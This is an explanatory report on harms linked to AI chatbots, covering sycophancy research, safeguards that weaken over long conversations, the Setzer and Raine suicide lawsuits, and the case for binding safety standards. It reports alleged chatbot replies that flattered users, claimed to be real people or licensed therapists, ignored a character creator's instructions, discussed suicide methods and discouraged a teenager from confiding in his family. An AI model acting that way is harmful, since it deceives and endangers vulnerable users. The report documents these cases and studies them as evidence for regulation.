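# Serious harms linked to AI chatbots and the case for binding safety standards

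## How consumer chatbots work and what a binding safety standard is

A consumer chatbot is a conversational AI product that a company offers directly to the public. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, and Character.AI, where users talk with invented characters. People use them for homework and coding, and also to talk about loneliness, illness and family conflict. Some users have died by suicide, killed someone or become delusional after long exchanges with a chatbot, and their families and a growing number of state governments blame the companies' product design. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a California bill on children and chatbots, lists eight cases between November 2023 and February 2026 in which someone alleges that a chatbot contributed to self-harm, suicide or violence involving a teenager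 or young adult. Under pressure from lawsuits, the companies have added protections, including parental controls at OpenAI and a ban on users under 18 at Character.AI. Whether lawmakers should also impose binding safety requirements depends a good deal on how chatbots come to give harmful replies.

California law uses a narrower term, companion chatbot, for a system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across conversations. General-purpose products such as ChatGPT can fall under this definition. The law defines the operator as the company that makes the chatbot available, and the operator bears the legal duties.

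### From predicting text to pleasing raters

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a network of adjustable numbers that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. In the first stage of training, the developer has the network predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a piece of text, then adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the network can continue almost any text plausibly, but the training does not check whether the continuation is true. At this stage, the model will continue a horror story as readily as a medical leaflet.

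Further training turns the model into an assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes this as teaching the model to play one character, the helpful "AI Assistant", out of the many it could imitate. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first tunes the model on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the high-rated kind more likely. Some scores measure correctness or safety. Others measure whether people like the answer, and these are the main source of sycophancy.

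Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when tuning on human ratings makes it worse. In this tuning, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts how often people prefer one answer to the other. The developer then trains the chatbot to give high-scoring answers while keeping it close to the original model. In the idealized case, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the score and β is how strongly the training favors high scores.

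Tuning makes the kind of answer raters prefer more likely. In a hypothetical example, a user states a mistaken belief, and the untuned model would agree 30% of the time and correct the user 70% of the time. If raters score every agreeing answer one point higher than every correcting answer, tuning with β = 1 raises agreement to 54%, and β = 2 raises it to 76%. If they score correcting answers one point higher instead, β = 1 lowers agreement to 14%.

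Shapira and colleagues tested which answers publicly available reward models favor in practice. They added a user's mistake to each of a set of factual quiz questions, generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with the models. Correcting answers scored higher on average for most questions, but agreeing answers scored higher for roughly 30 to 40% of them. The study did not test the reward models used in commercial chatbots, and quiz questions are very different from conversations about a marriage or a diagnosis. The researchers suggest that raters may favor a wrong answer because agreement feels supportive or because they share the mistake.

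Ordinary users rate responses too. After OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model for being too flattering, it wrote that thumbs-up and thumbs-down data can favor more agreeable responses.

Advice can't be checked against an answer key, so researchers have to measure flattery in it differently. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. On posts from a Reddit forum whose community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. People in their experiments also trusted the flattering model more and were keener to use it again, which gives companies a commercial reason to leave the flattery in.

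The June 2026 draft of the bill that the Assembly Committee analyzed defines a reply as sycophantic only if it validates the user's preferences with the primary purpose or effect of "optimizing engagement". A researcher can score flattery from the text alone, but an inspector applying the draft would also need to know the flattery's purpose or its effect on usage.

### Memory, persona and long conversations

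A language model on its own retains nothing from one chat to the next. At each turn, the chatbot's software feeds it the conversation so far, and it computes a reply from that text. A chatbot with persistent memory can use earlier conversations in later ones, usually by extracting short notes from old chats and pasting the relevant ones into the new prompt.

Those notes can make a model more likely to repeat a user's mistakes. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested this by generating conversations in which a user voiced a misconception, then asking the model a related question. It measured how often a model that had answered correctly without any history switched to the user's wrong answer. On moral questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it had the full earlier conversation, and 41.2% of the time when Mem0, a commercial memory product, had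 condensed that conversation into notes. On science questions, the rate rose less, from 1.1% to 3.5%. The step that extracted the notes tended to keep the user's belief and drop the reply that had corrected it.

Results from real use are more mixed. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 American students and tested how a memory profile of each student affected personal advice. Overly agreeable answers rose by 45% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 16% with GPT 4.1 Mini, but did not change significantly with GPT 5.1. The GPT 5.1 result matters for regulation because it suggests that chatbots can use memory without becoming more sycophantic.

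A warm, human-like persona can make a chatbot less reliable. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, retrained five models to write more warmly. The rate of wrong answers rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness. The warm models were also about 40% more likely to affirm a user's false belief. Retraining on curt, neutral answers did not consistently cause these problems, so the warmth itself is probably the cause. These results are compatible with Cheng and colleagues' finding that a friendly tone made no significant difference to how far a flattering reply swayed its reader, because that study changed only the tone of replies, while training models to be warm also changed the content.

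OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that the company's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. A chatbot might give a hotline number when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks the company's rules. *DelusionEval* (2026), a set of tests built on real user conversations, also reports that longer context raised the rates of several behaviors linked to delusions. The subject of the conversation matters too. Lu and colleagues ran simulated conversations of up to 15 turns with three openly available models and used the models' internal activity to track how far each moved from its Assistant character. The models stayed close to it during coding and writing help but drifted in therapy-like talk. A test that asks one question in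 an empty chat will not reproduce any of these conditions, all of which may be present when a distressed user returns to the same warm chatbot every night.

### The layers of safeguard

A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent harm, and chatbot operators use several together. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests and to steer a person in crisis toward help. Operators also add filters, usually classifiers, which are smaller programs that label text as dangerous or safe and can block a reply before the user sees it. OpenAI has acknowledged that its classifiers sometimes rated a message as less severe than it was and let through content they should have blocked.

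The next layer is account and product rules, such as break reminders, parental controls, limits for minors and bans. Rules for minors work only as well as the operator's age assurance, which is any method of establishing or estimating whether a user is a minor. The outermost layer is human review. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag conversations, trained reviewers read them in context, and the company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. In August 2025 it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy. A crisis protocol, the operator's fixed procedure for detecting and responding to signs of suicide or self-harm, can use all of these layers.

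Signs of danger may appear only across many messages, so operators have begun to build safeguards that take earlier messages into account. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short temporary notes on earlier warning signs that the model can use in a later chat. The company reports that its latest updates improved safe responses by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. It does not give the underlying rates, so outsiders cannot tell how often the chatbot still fails.

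### What each kind of evidence can prove

Most of what the public knows about individual cases comes from complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. A complaint gives one side's account, including messages selected by the family's lawyers, and doesn't establish that the account is true. In its answer, the company admits or denies each allegation. Any fact it admits is settled for that case, while the allegations it denies remain in dispute.

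Early on, the company may also ask the judge to dismiss the suit. The judge then assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether the law would offer a remedy. If the family wins this ruling, it can continue its suit, but the court has not yet found that the chatbot did what the family alleges.

A complete chat log is good evidence of what appeared on the screen, but it can't show what the user would have done without the chatbot. Researchers can also count how often particular responses occur across many logs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that after users disclosed suicidal or self-harm thoughts, the chatbot encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9% of cases. A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which user and chatbot build up a false belief that the user holds more and more firmly. The figure therefore describes conversations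 that had already gone badly and is weak evidence about ordinary use.

Showing that a chatbot's behavior causes harm requires a controlled experiment. Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. The flattered group came out about 25% more convinced of being in the right and about 10% less willing to make amends. Because the model's behavior was the planned difference between the groups, these effects can be attributed to it. But each person had only one eight-turn chat, the outcome was mild, and no ethics board would let researchers run the same experiment on suicidal people. Simulated users avoid the ethical problem. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested two chatbots this way and acknowledges that it used few conversations, only 20 turns each, and a simulated user that nobody had calibrated against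 real ones. Such a test measures the chatbot's replies but not their effect on a person.

Population statistics, such as the share of users whose messages show signs of mania in a given week, indicate how many people may be at risk, including some who were ill before they started using the chatbot.

### Three meanings of "the chatbot caused it"

A chatbot can cause a harm, contribute to it, or fail to prevent it. Suppose a woman stops taking her heart medication and ends up in the hospital. The chatbot caused the harm if it wrongly told her the tablets were unnecessary and she would otherwise have kept taking them. It contributed if she already distrusted the tablets, a neighbor had encouraged her doubts, and the chatbot agreed with her every evening for a month. In that case she might have stopped anyway, though perhaps later. The chatbot failed to prevent the harm if she had already stopped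 when she told it about her chest pains, and it responded sympathetically but didn't advise her to call a doctor.

The same hospital record fits all three versions, and many of the same messages may too. The versions differ in her state of mind before the chats and what she would have done otherwise, neither of which is in the logs. The Assembly Committee notes that experts do not go as far as claiming that chatbots cause psychosis, although psychiatrists report more patients with delusions after prolonged use. Contribution is easier to support than sole causation, and it can be enough in American law, where a cause need not be the only one. Failure to prevent harm counts against a company only if the company had a duty to act, which a statute can create.

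### A duty, a test, an outside check and a penalty

A binding safety standard has four parts: a duty, a test of compliance, an independent check of the test result, and a legal penalty for operators that fail. For example, the duty might be that a chatbot must refer any user who voices suicidal thoughts to a crisis line, whether this happens in the first message or the two-hundredth. The test might be a thousand simulated conversations of at least two hundred messages each, with a maximum number of failures. A regulator or an independent auditor with no financial stake in the result must then check it.

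A binding safety standard weakens quickly if any one part is missing. Without a test, "reasonable measures" means whatever the operator's lawyers can defend. Without an outside check, the operator grades itself, and without a penalty, it can fail and carry on. The June 2026 draft of the California bill that later became Adam's Law included a risk assessment (a documented evaluation of the harms a product could cause and the measures against them), yearly independent audits and civil penalties, but it left the rules for the audits to the state's attorney general. The test was therefore still to be written, and it is probably the hardest part to write. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models did about as well as the originals on most standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and refusal, so an operator could pass a badly chosen test with a dangerous product.

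A voluntary commitment may contain the same promise as a binding standard. In May 2025 OpenAI pledged to block launches over behavior problems such as deception or a bad personality, even when user trials looked good. The pledge is sensible, but the company chooses the measurements, judges the results and can drop the pledge without being fined.

Liability after the event provides a penalty and an outside judge but no advance test. A family can sue only after suffering a loss, and must then prove causation in one of the senses above, often by arguing that the product had a design defect, a flaw in its design that makes it unreasonably dangerous. Lawsuits have major advantages over a standard because they can address harms that no legislator thought to list and can force a company to hand over internal documents. But they are slow, and an operator learns what would have been safe enough only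 from the verdict. Trade associations that opposed the California bill had the opposite complaint, that its requirements were too prescriptive, and a startup group said the costs would fall hardest on small firms. Lawmakers can use both tools. The draft included audits and civil penalties, and also gave children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, a right to sue.

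## Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide on February 28, 2024, after ten months of role-play with chatbots on Character.AI. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Her suit led to one of the first federal rulings on whether a chatbot can count as a defective product. The case never reached trial, so nearly every detail of how Sewell used the app remains an allegation.

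### Ten months of role-play

The company or an ordinary user can create a Character.AI chatbot, called a character, by writing a name, a description and a greeting. A language model writes everything the character says after that. Users can also adopt a persona of their own. Garcia alleges in her complaint, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), that Sewell joined in April 2023, called himself Aegon or Daenero, and talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen. Some of these conversations were sexual. Garcia says Sewell had mentioned his real age in his chats and was too young to understand that Daenerys was not real, though a defender of the product could read the sexual conversations as fiction between two invented nobles. In his journal, Sewell listed his "life experiences with Daenerys" among the things he was grateful for.

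Setzer's parents saw only his decline. He quit the junior varsity basketball team, his school cited him six times for lateness, and a teacher caught him asleep in class. He spent his snack money on the $9.99 monthly subscription. In late 2023 a therapist who had never heard of Character.AI saw him five times, diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder, and advised less time on social media.

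Garcia alleges that after Sewell voiced suicidal thoughts, the Daenerys character kept returning to the subject and asked whether he had a plan. She also alleges that when he expressed doubts about the plan, the character replied that this was no reason not to go through with it. On February 23, after trouble at school, his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and told Daenerys that he would come home to her. The character urged him to do so, and he died shortly afterward. A filter that checked only the last few messages would probably have missed the danger, because "come home" is an ordinary line in a fantasy about separated lovers and is alarming only in light of the earlier talk of suicide.

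Users can edit a character's replies, and Garcia herself points out that some replies in Sewell's surviving chat logs are labeled "edited". She could not tell whether the original replies were more or less harmful, and expected the company to have them.

### What Garcia blamed and how the companies answered

Much of Garcia's complaint concerns missing safeguards. She says the app had no real age check, did not alert parents or offer help when a child talked of suicide, and disclosed only in small print that characters' statements were made up. Until about July 2024, the company rated it as suitable for 12-year-olds. She also objects to characters that stammered, showed the "typing" dots of a human correspondent and insisted they were real people. When her lawyers opened an account as a 13-year-old and asked a featured character called "Mental Health Helper" whether it was a real doctor, it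 replied that it was a real person and not a bot. Sewell had used a character that claimed to be a licensed therapist and had taken part in at least 27.4 million chats by August 2024. Testifying to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) also criticized chatbot memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

Her case against Google relies on the founders' history with the company. Both men had worked there on LaMDA, an early conversational model that Google refused to release, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left in 2021 to start Character Technologies, which later used Google's cloud computers. In August 2024 Google rehired them in a $2.7 billion deal that included a license to the startup's model.

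Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the suit. It argued that the First Amendment protects its users' right to receive what the characters write, that the app is a service and so is not covered by product liability law, and that the company had no special relationship with Sewell that would create a duty to protect him. Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Value the Markets' *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* reports that, outside court, Character Technologies said it wanted to offer a space that was "engaging and safe", and that the developers' lawyers warned of a "chilling effect" on the AI industry.

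### The ruling of May 2025

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the suit proceed. She assumed Garcia's allegations were true, as judges do at this stage.

On product liability, Conway distinguished between a product and the ideas it conveys. In Florida a maker is strictly liable for a defective product, meaning the injured person need not prove carelessness. But American courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products, and have rejected such claims over a video game and over *Dungeons & Dragons* books that families blamed for deaths. Conway relied instead on a Florida case in which a driver for the ride-hailing company Lyft hit someone, who blamed the app for distracting the driver. That judge treated the app as a product because the claim arose from how it worked and not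 from any idea it expressed.

Conway applied the same test to Character.AI. She held that the app is a product so far as Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app and not from "ideas or expressions within the app". She treated the missing age checks and reporting tools, the characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to screen out indecent content as matters of design. She treated the characters' sexual talk and remarks about suicide as content, but reasoned that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects".

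That connection would have been harder to defend at trial. A design claim is strongest when the missing feature can be described without quoting a conversation. An age check is plainly a design feature, and a jury could ask whether one would have kept Sewell out. But a character's stammer is text generated by the same model that generated the love scenes.

On negligence, Conway accepted part of the company's argument. Florida normally imposes a duty to prevent a suicide only on defendants who have custody of the person, such as hospitals, and Garcia conceded that nobody at Character Technologies had custody of her son. But Florida also imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others and who can control that risk. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew of the dangers before releasing the app, and Conway found that allegation sufficient. The ruling matters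 beyond Florida because the duty arose from releasing the product and did not depend on a chatbot statute.

In the free-speech part of the ruling, Conway first held that the company may invoke its users' right to receive speech, much as a beer seller once challenged a law on behalf of the young men it could not serve. She then considered whether the characters' output is speech. The defendants compared it to video game dialogue and social media posts, which the First Amendment protects, but Conway said they had not explained the similarity. Courts protect games because they communicate ideas, and she doubted that a language model's output expresses anyone's choice to convey a message. She took that doubt from Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked in a 2024 opinion whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves decisions about content to an AI. Newspapers often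 reported this part of the ruling as a finding that chatbots have no free-speech rights, but Conway did not go that far.

Conway concluded only that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output is speech "at this stage", and the company could have raised the defense again with more evidence. She also did not decide whether the First Amendment would block a claim about missing age checks if the output were speech. The free-speech group FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls her analysis "cursory" and notes that defendants have no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. The criticism has some merit, since people plainly read chatbot replies for their ideas, but it applies more to Garcia's complaints about what the characters wrote than to her complaint that nobody checked her son's age.

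Garcia could also pursue her claims that the company failed to warn users, deceived them into believing characters were real, broke a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online for a minor, and profited unfairly from Sewell's fees and data. Conway let her proceed against Google on the theories that it supplied a component of a defective product and helped to build it in, and that it knowingly gave the company substantial help.

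Conway dismissed one claim entirely, the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida law usually requires offensive physical contact for conduct to be outrageous enough to support such a claim, and the alleged conduct was in any case aimed at Sewell while his mother was not present. Conway also dismissed Google's parent company, Alphabet, at Garcia's request. She gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence on whether a Florida court had jurisdiction over the two founders, who live in California.

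### Section 230 and chatbots

Character Technologies did not invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which might seem the obvious defense for an internet company. The 1996 US law protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. If one user defames another on Facebook, the victim can sue the author but not Meta. Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims* lists three conditions for this protection: the defendant must provide an interactive computer service, the claim must treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of some information, and someone else must have provided that information.

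A chatbot company has trouble meeting the third condition because its own model writes the replies. Reason reports that Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote the law, believes it does not cover AI output. Character.AI had a somewhat better argument than most companies because users had created many of its characters. To prepare for that argument, Garcia's lawyers created a character instructed never to kiss anyone, but it "kissed" the test user after a few exchanges. Another, instructed never to curse, supplied a list of curse words on request. If the model overrides the instructions of the user who created the character, the company is the more plausible author. Pete Furlong, a policy researcher at the nonprofit Center for Humane Technology, told Fortune (2025) that the company's silence on Section 230 was a kind of recognition that the defense is probably not valid for chatbots.

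Companies also have a tactical reason not to invoke Section 230 alongside the First Amendment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* points out that a company invoking both risks a ruling that AI output is not speech, and could then lose both protections. The institute adds that nobody has materially raised Section 230 in a case over AI-generated text, which is slightly overstated because Meta raised it over advertisements.

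In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors blamed Meta for fraudulent Facebook ads that its AI tools had helped scammers write. In March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg, of the federal court for Northern California, refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He reasoned that Meta had created the wording, even though the scammers had inspired it. On the same day he dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, under Section 230 because the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) suggests that, on one reading of *Bouck*, Section 230 protects a model that repeats a user's words but not one that composes new ones. In June Seeborg still dismissed the investors' suit because a federal securities law barred it.

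Courts have applied defamation law in other chatbot cases. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation suit over false statements by ChatGPT. The court found that, given the product's warnings, no reasonable reader would take the statements as fact. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) presents the case as an example of ordinary defamation law. In July 2026 a Delaware judge relied on ordinary defamation precedents in letting the activist Robby Starbuck pursue Google over false accusations by its Bard chatbot, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

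No American court is known to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's own replies. In August 2026, Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) still called the law's application to generated output "an issue of first impression". That month the federal appeals court for the western states ruled in a social media case that Section 230 is a defense against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Techdirt objects that this destroys the law's main value, which was to end weak cases early. A chatbot company that invoked Section 230 might now face a long case before learning whether the law protects it.

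Free speech remains the more active defense. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that in October 2026 a widow was arguing in federal court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI. She alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan an attack at Florida State University.

### The age ban, the settlements and Kentucky's suit

Character.AI ended open-ended chat for users under 18 in November 2025. This went further than most of what Garcia had asked for, but the company did so voluntarily. In a later court filing, 40 attorneys general objected that the company's restrictions on minors were incomplete and easy to get around, and that a future owner could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

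In January 2026 Garcia agreed to settle with Character Technologies and Google, as did families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The terms were not published. A settlement spares a grieving family years of litigation and can pay more reliably than a jury. But it meant that no jury would decide whether the app was defective or caused Sewell's death, and no appeals court would review Conway's ruling, which other judges may follow but are not bound by. It also ended the search for evidence before a trial could make the company's internal documents public.

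Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies and its founders in state court the next day. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) summarizes the five counts. Coleman alleges that the company marketed the app as safe for children while exposing them to sexual content and self-harm material, and that it collected their data without parental consent. He also alleges that some characters imitated figures from *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*. He seeks $2,000 for each willful violation. Because the state is suing over the company's conduct toward the public, it does not need to establish one child's state of mind. Horwitz's *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Reuters, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Coleman added allegations that characters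 had sometimes advised users to injure, starve or kill themselves. No court is known to have ruled on any of these allegations.

### Bankruptcy and the sale of the chats

Four days after that report, Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) gives the filing date as October 12. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises the sale of its assets and the payment of its debts. AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process, Proposes to Sell Some Assets to Disney* (2026) reports that the company estimated its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million each.

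The assets included millions of people's private conversations. Two days after the bankruptcy filing, the 40 attorneys general asked for privacy and safety protections in any sale. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's draft contract contained none of their nine conditions. The judge could still impose them when approving a sale. The attorneys general had also reserved the right to challenge any proposed sale, according to the Illinois Attorney General.

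The auction ended in early December. Smirks and Pangs, a newly formed company, won the platform, including its app, brand and AI models, with a bid of over $32 million. For $20 million, Disney won a license to some of the technology, along with certain legal claims held by Character.AI. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI said that user data would move to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. The deal covers 21 million accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, dates the hearing on whether to approve the sales to December 7 and 8.

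Keeping minors' chats from the buyer protects the minors' privacy, but a family that has not yet sued would need those chats as evidence, including any original versions of replies labeled "edited." Someone therefore has to preserve them under seal after the company sells its business.

Money is the larger problem for such a family. The two bids total a little over $52 million, including more than $7 million that is not cash. Secured lenders and bankruptcy costs are paid first. People with injury claims usually share whatever is left with the other ordinary creditors, unless insurance covers their claims. Bankruptcy also pauses most private suits against the company. Kentucky can generally continue its case, because the law exempts governments enforcing safety and consumer rules, but it cannot collect penalties outside the bankruptcy process. An order against the old company might not bind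 the new owner, since buyers in these sales usually take the assets free of past claims.

Google, by contrast, has the money to pay families. A family that settled in January may already have received money from Google, but a family that comes forward now would have to sue and prove that Google helped to build a defective product or knowingly assisted the company that sold it. Conway held only that Garcia had alleged enough to pursue these claims.

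## Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT for homework. Unlike the role-play app Sewell Setzer used, ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant. Adam died by suicide on April 11, 2025, about seven months after he started using it regularly. In August 2025, his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. A single California judge is now handling *Raine v. OpenAI* and more than 30 similar suits. No court is known to have decided whether ChatGPT contributed to Adam's death. California has named a chatbot law after him.

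### From homework to crisis

After Adam died, the Raines searched his devices and found the conversations. Their *Complaint* (Raine and Raine, 2025) quotes the chats at length, using passages the family's lawyers chose.

In September 2024 Adam was asking ChatGPT about geometry, chemical symbols, the Hundred Years' War and Spanish verbs, and whether a biochemistry degree could lead to medical school. In October he used it to study California's driving rules. Late that fall he wrote that he felt lonely, anxious and without happiness. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and asked whether he wanted to explore his feelings further. When he called life meaningless, it linked his outlook to absurdism and nihilism and asked what still mattered to him. He answered that he lived for his family.

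A thoughtful friend might have written much the same. The Raines object that ChatGPT did not suggest seeing a mental health professional when Adam first described these feelings. That criticism is reasonable, but it would not support a lawsuit by itself.

In December Adam wrote that he found the possibility of suicide calming. ChatGPT replied sympathetically and said that many anxious people take comfort in imagining an "escape hatch". The Raines allege that from January it gave him information about suicide methods, sometimes with crisis resources. In March he asked whether it would consider him suicidal. It correctly described what he was telling it as suicidal ideation and continued the conversation.

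The Raines allege that Adam told ChatGPT about four suicide attempts between March 22 and April 4. ChatGPT suggested medical attention after the last two. But it also advised him on hiding an injury, and when he said that his mother had not noticed it, ChatGPT replied, "You're not invisible to me." After he described a difficult talk with her, ChatGPT said it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain. He then wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT urged him not to. This exchange is probably the most damaging in the complaint, because Adam was looking for a way to let another person know and ChatGPT discouraged him.

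On April 10 he wrote that he did not want his parents to blame themselves. ChatGPT answered that he did not owe them his survival and offered to help him write them a letter. Hours before his death, he sent a photograph of what he had prepared. According to his parents, ChatGPT answered his questions about it and told him he could talk without being judged.

### 377 flagged messages

By the Raines' count, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. They also say OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, rating 181 of them more than 50% likely to contain it and 23 more than 90% likely. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April. By March, Adam was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT, and its memory had stored his age and his description of the chatbot as his "primary lifeline".

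The figure of 1,275 is weaker evidence than it looks. A chatbot's replies are usually much longer than a teenager's messages, and a reply that gives a suicide hotline number counts toward the total just as a harmful one does. The flags are stronger evidence, but it matters when they were made. The Raines say OpenAI's systems made them while Adam was alive. However, OpenAI also offers its moderation software to outside developers, so lawyers could have produced similar scores afterward. Only the company's records can show what its systems flagged at the time.

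The Raines' central allegation is that OpenAI's systems did not act on the flags. They say the systems never ended a conversation, notified Adam's parents or required a handover to a human. They contrast this with the treatment of copyright, where a user who asks for the full text of a book gets a refusal, while OpenAI's written rules for the model told it only to "take extra care" over suicide. The same rules told the model to refuse self-harm requests but also to assume "best intentions", which the Raines call an impossible combination. The model can follow both instructions when a stranger sends a first message, but after months of explicit statements from Adam, it had little basis for assuming best intentions.

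The copyright comparison is good evidence that OpenAI could make ChatGPT refuse, but weaker evidence that ending the chat would have been right. Refusing a user a free book does little harm, but Adam had written that only ChatGPT knew about his suicide attempts, and cutting him off might have left him with nobody. A better design would have had ChatGPT stop giving harmful answers and bring in a person.

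Detecting danger and acting on it are separate engineering problems. A filter produces a score, and the company must decide beforehand which scores trigger which action: blocking the reply, showing a hotline, sending the chat to a reviewer or alerting a parent. The more intrusive the action, the more harm a false alarm does. A filter that wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless messages would flag two million out of a billion, and no company could telephone two million families. This is a good reason not to call a parent over one flag, but it doesn't justify doing nothing about hundreds of flags on one 16-year-old's account. Based on the Raines' figures, a rule that sent any minor's account to a human reviewer after ten flags in a week would have caught Adam's by April at the latest. The burden of such a rule would depend on how many other accounts it caught.

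Better use of the flags would not have caught everything, because the filter also missed signs of danger. According to the Raines, it scored the photograph from Adam's last night at 0% for self-harm risk. Yet after he explained the picture, ChatGPT wrote, "I know what you're asking." That reply acknowledged a danger the filter had missed, but apparently no mechanism passed it on to anyone who could help.

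### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published its statement that safeguards can degrade in long conversations. The post did not name Adam but referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. OpenAI also said it was still researching how to make the model respond properly when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and then opens another.

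The post gave no measurement of the weakening, but the Raines found one in the system card, a technical and safety summary, that OpenAI had published for GPT-5 three weeks earlier. Adam had used an older model, GPT-4o. When testers asked GPT-4o single questions seeking self-harm instructions, it responded safely 100% of the time. In conversations of several turns, which are closer to real use, its score fell to 73.5%. The second test may also have used harder material, so conversation length may not explain the whole drop.

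Heavy use would be risky even if safeguards never weakened. Suppose each reply has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking the safety rules, so that the chatbot would be rated 99.9% safe in a test of single questions. Adam and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day, about half of them presumably replies from ChatGPT. At that rate, the chance of at least one unsafe reply is about 28% in a day and 90% in a week.

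The model's safeguards can also weaken during long conversations. After hundreds of intimate, accepting replies, the model is likely to produce another. If the developer's safety training consisted mostly of short exchanges, it also gave the model few examples of changing course late in a long one. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI's post describes the effect without establishing its cause.

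The company's later work suggests that the problem is at least partly fixable. In May 2026 OpenAI reported that carrying safety notes from one chat to another had improved safe responses by 39% in its suicide and self-harm tests of GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. The notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some may misdescribe what a user said. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes, so the added caution seems to have done little to make those replies worse.

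### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer to the lawsuit on November 25, 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI mainly argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that his full chat history shows the chatbot did not cause his death.

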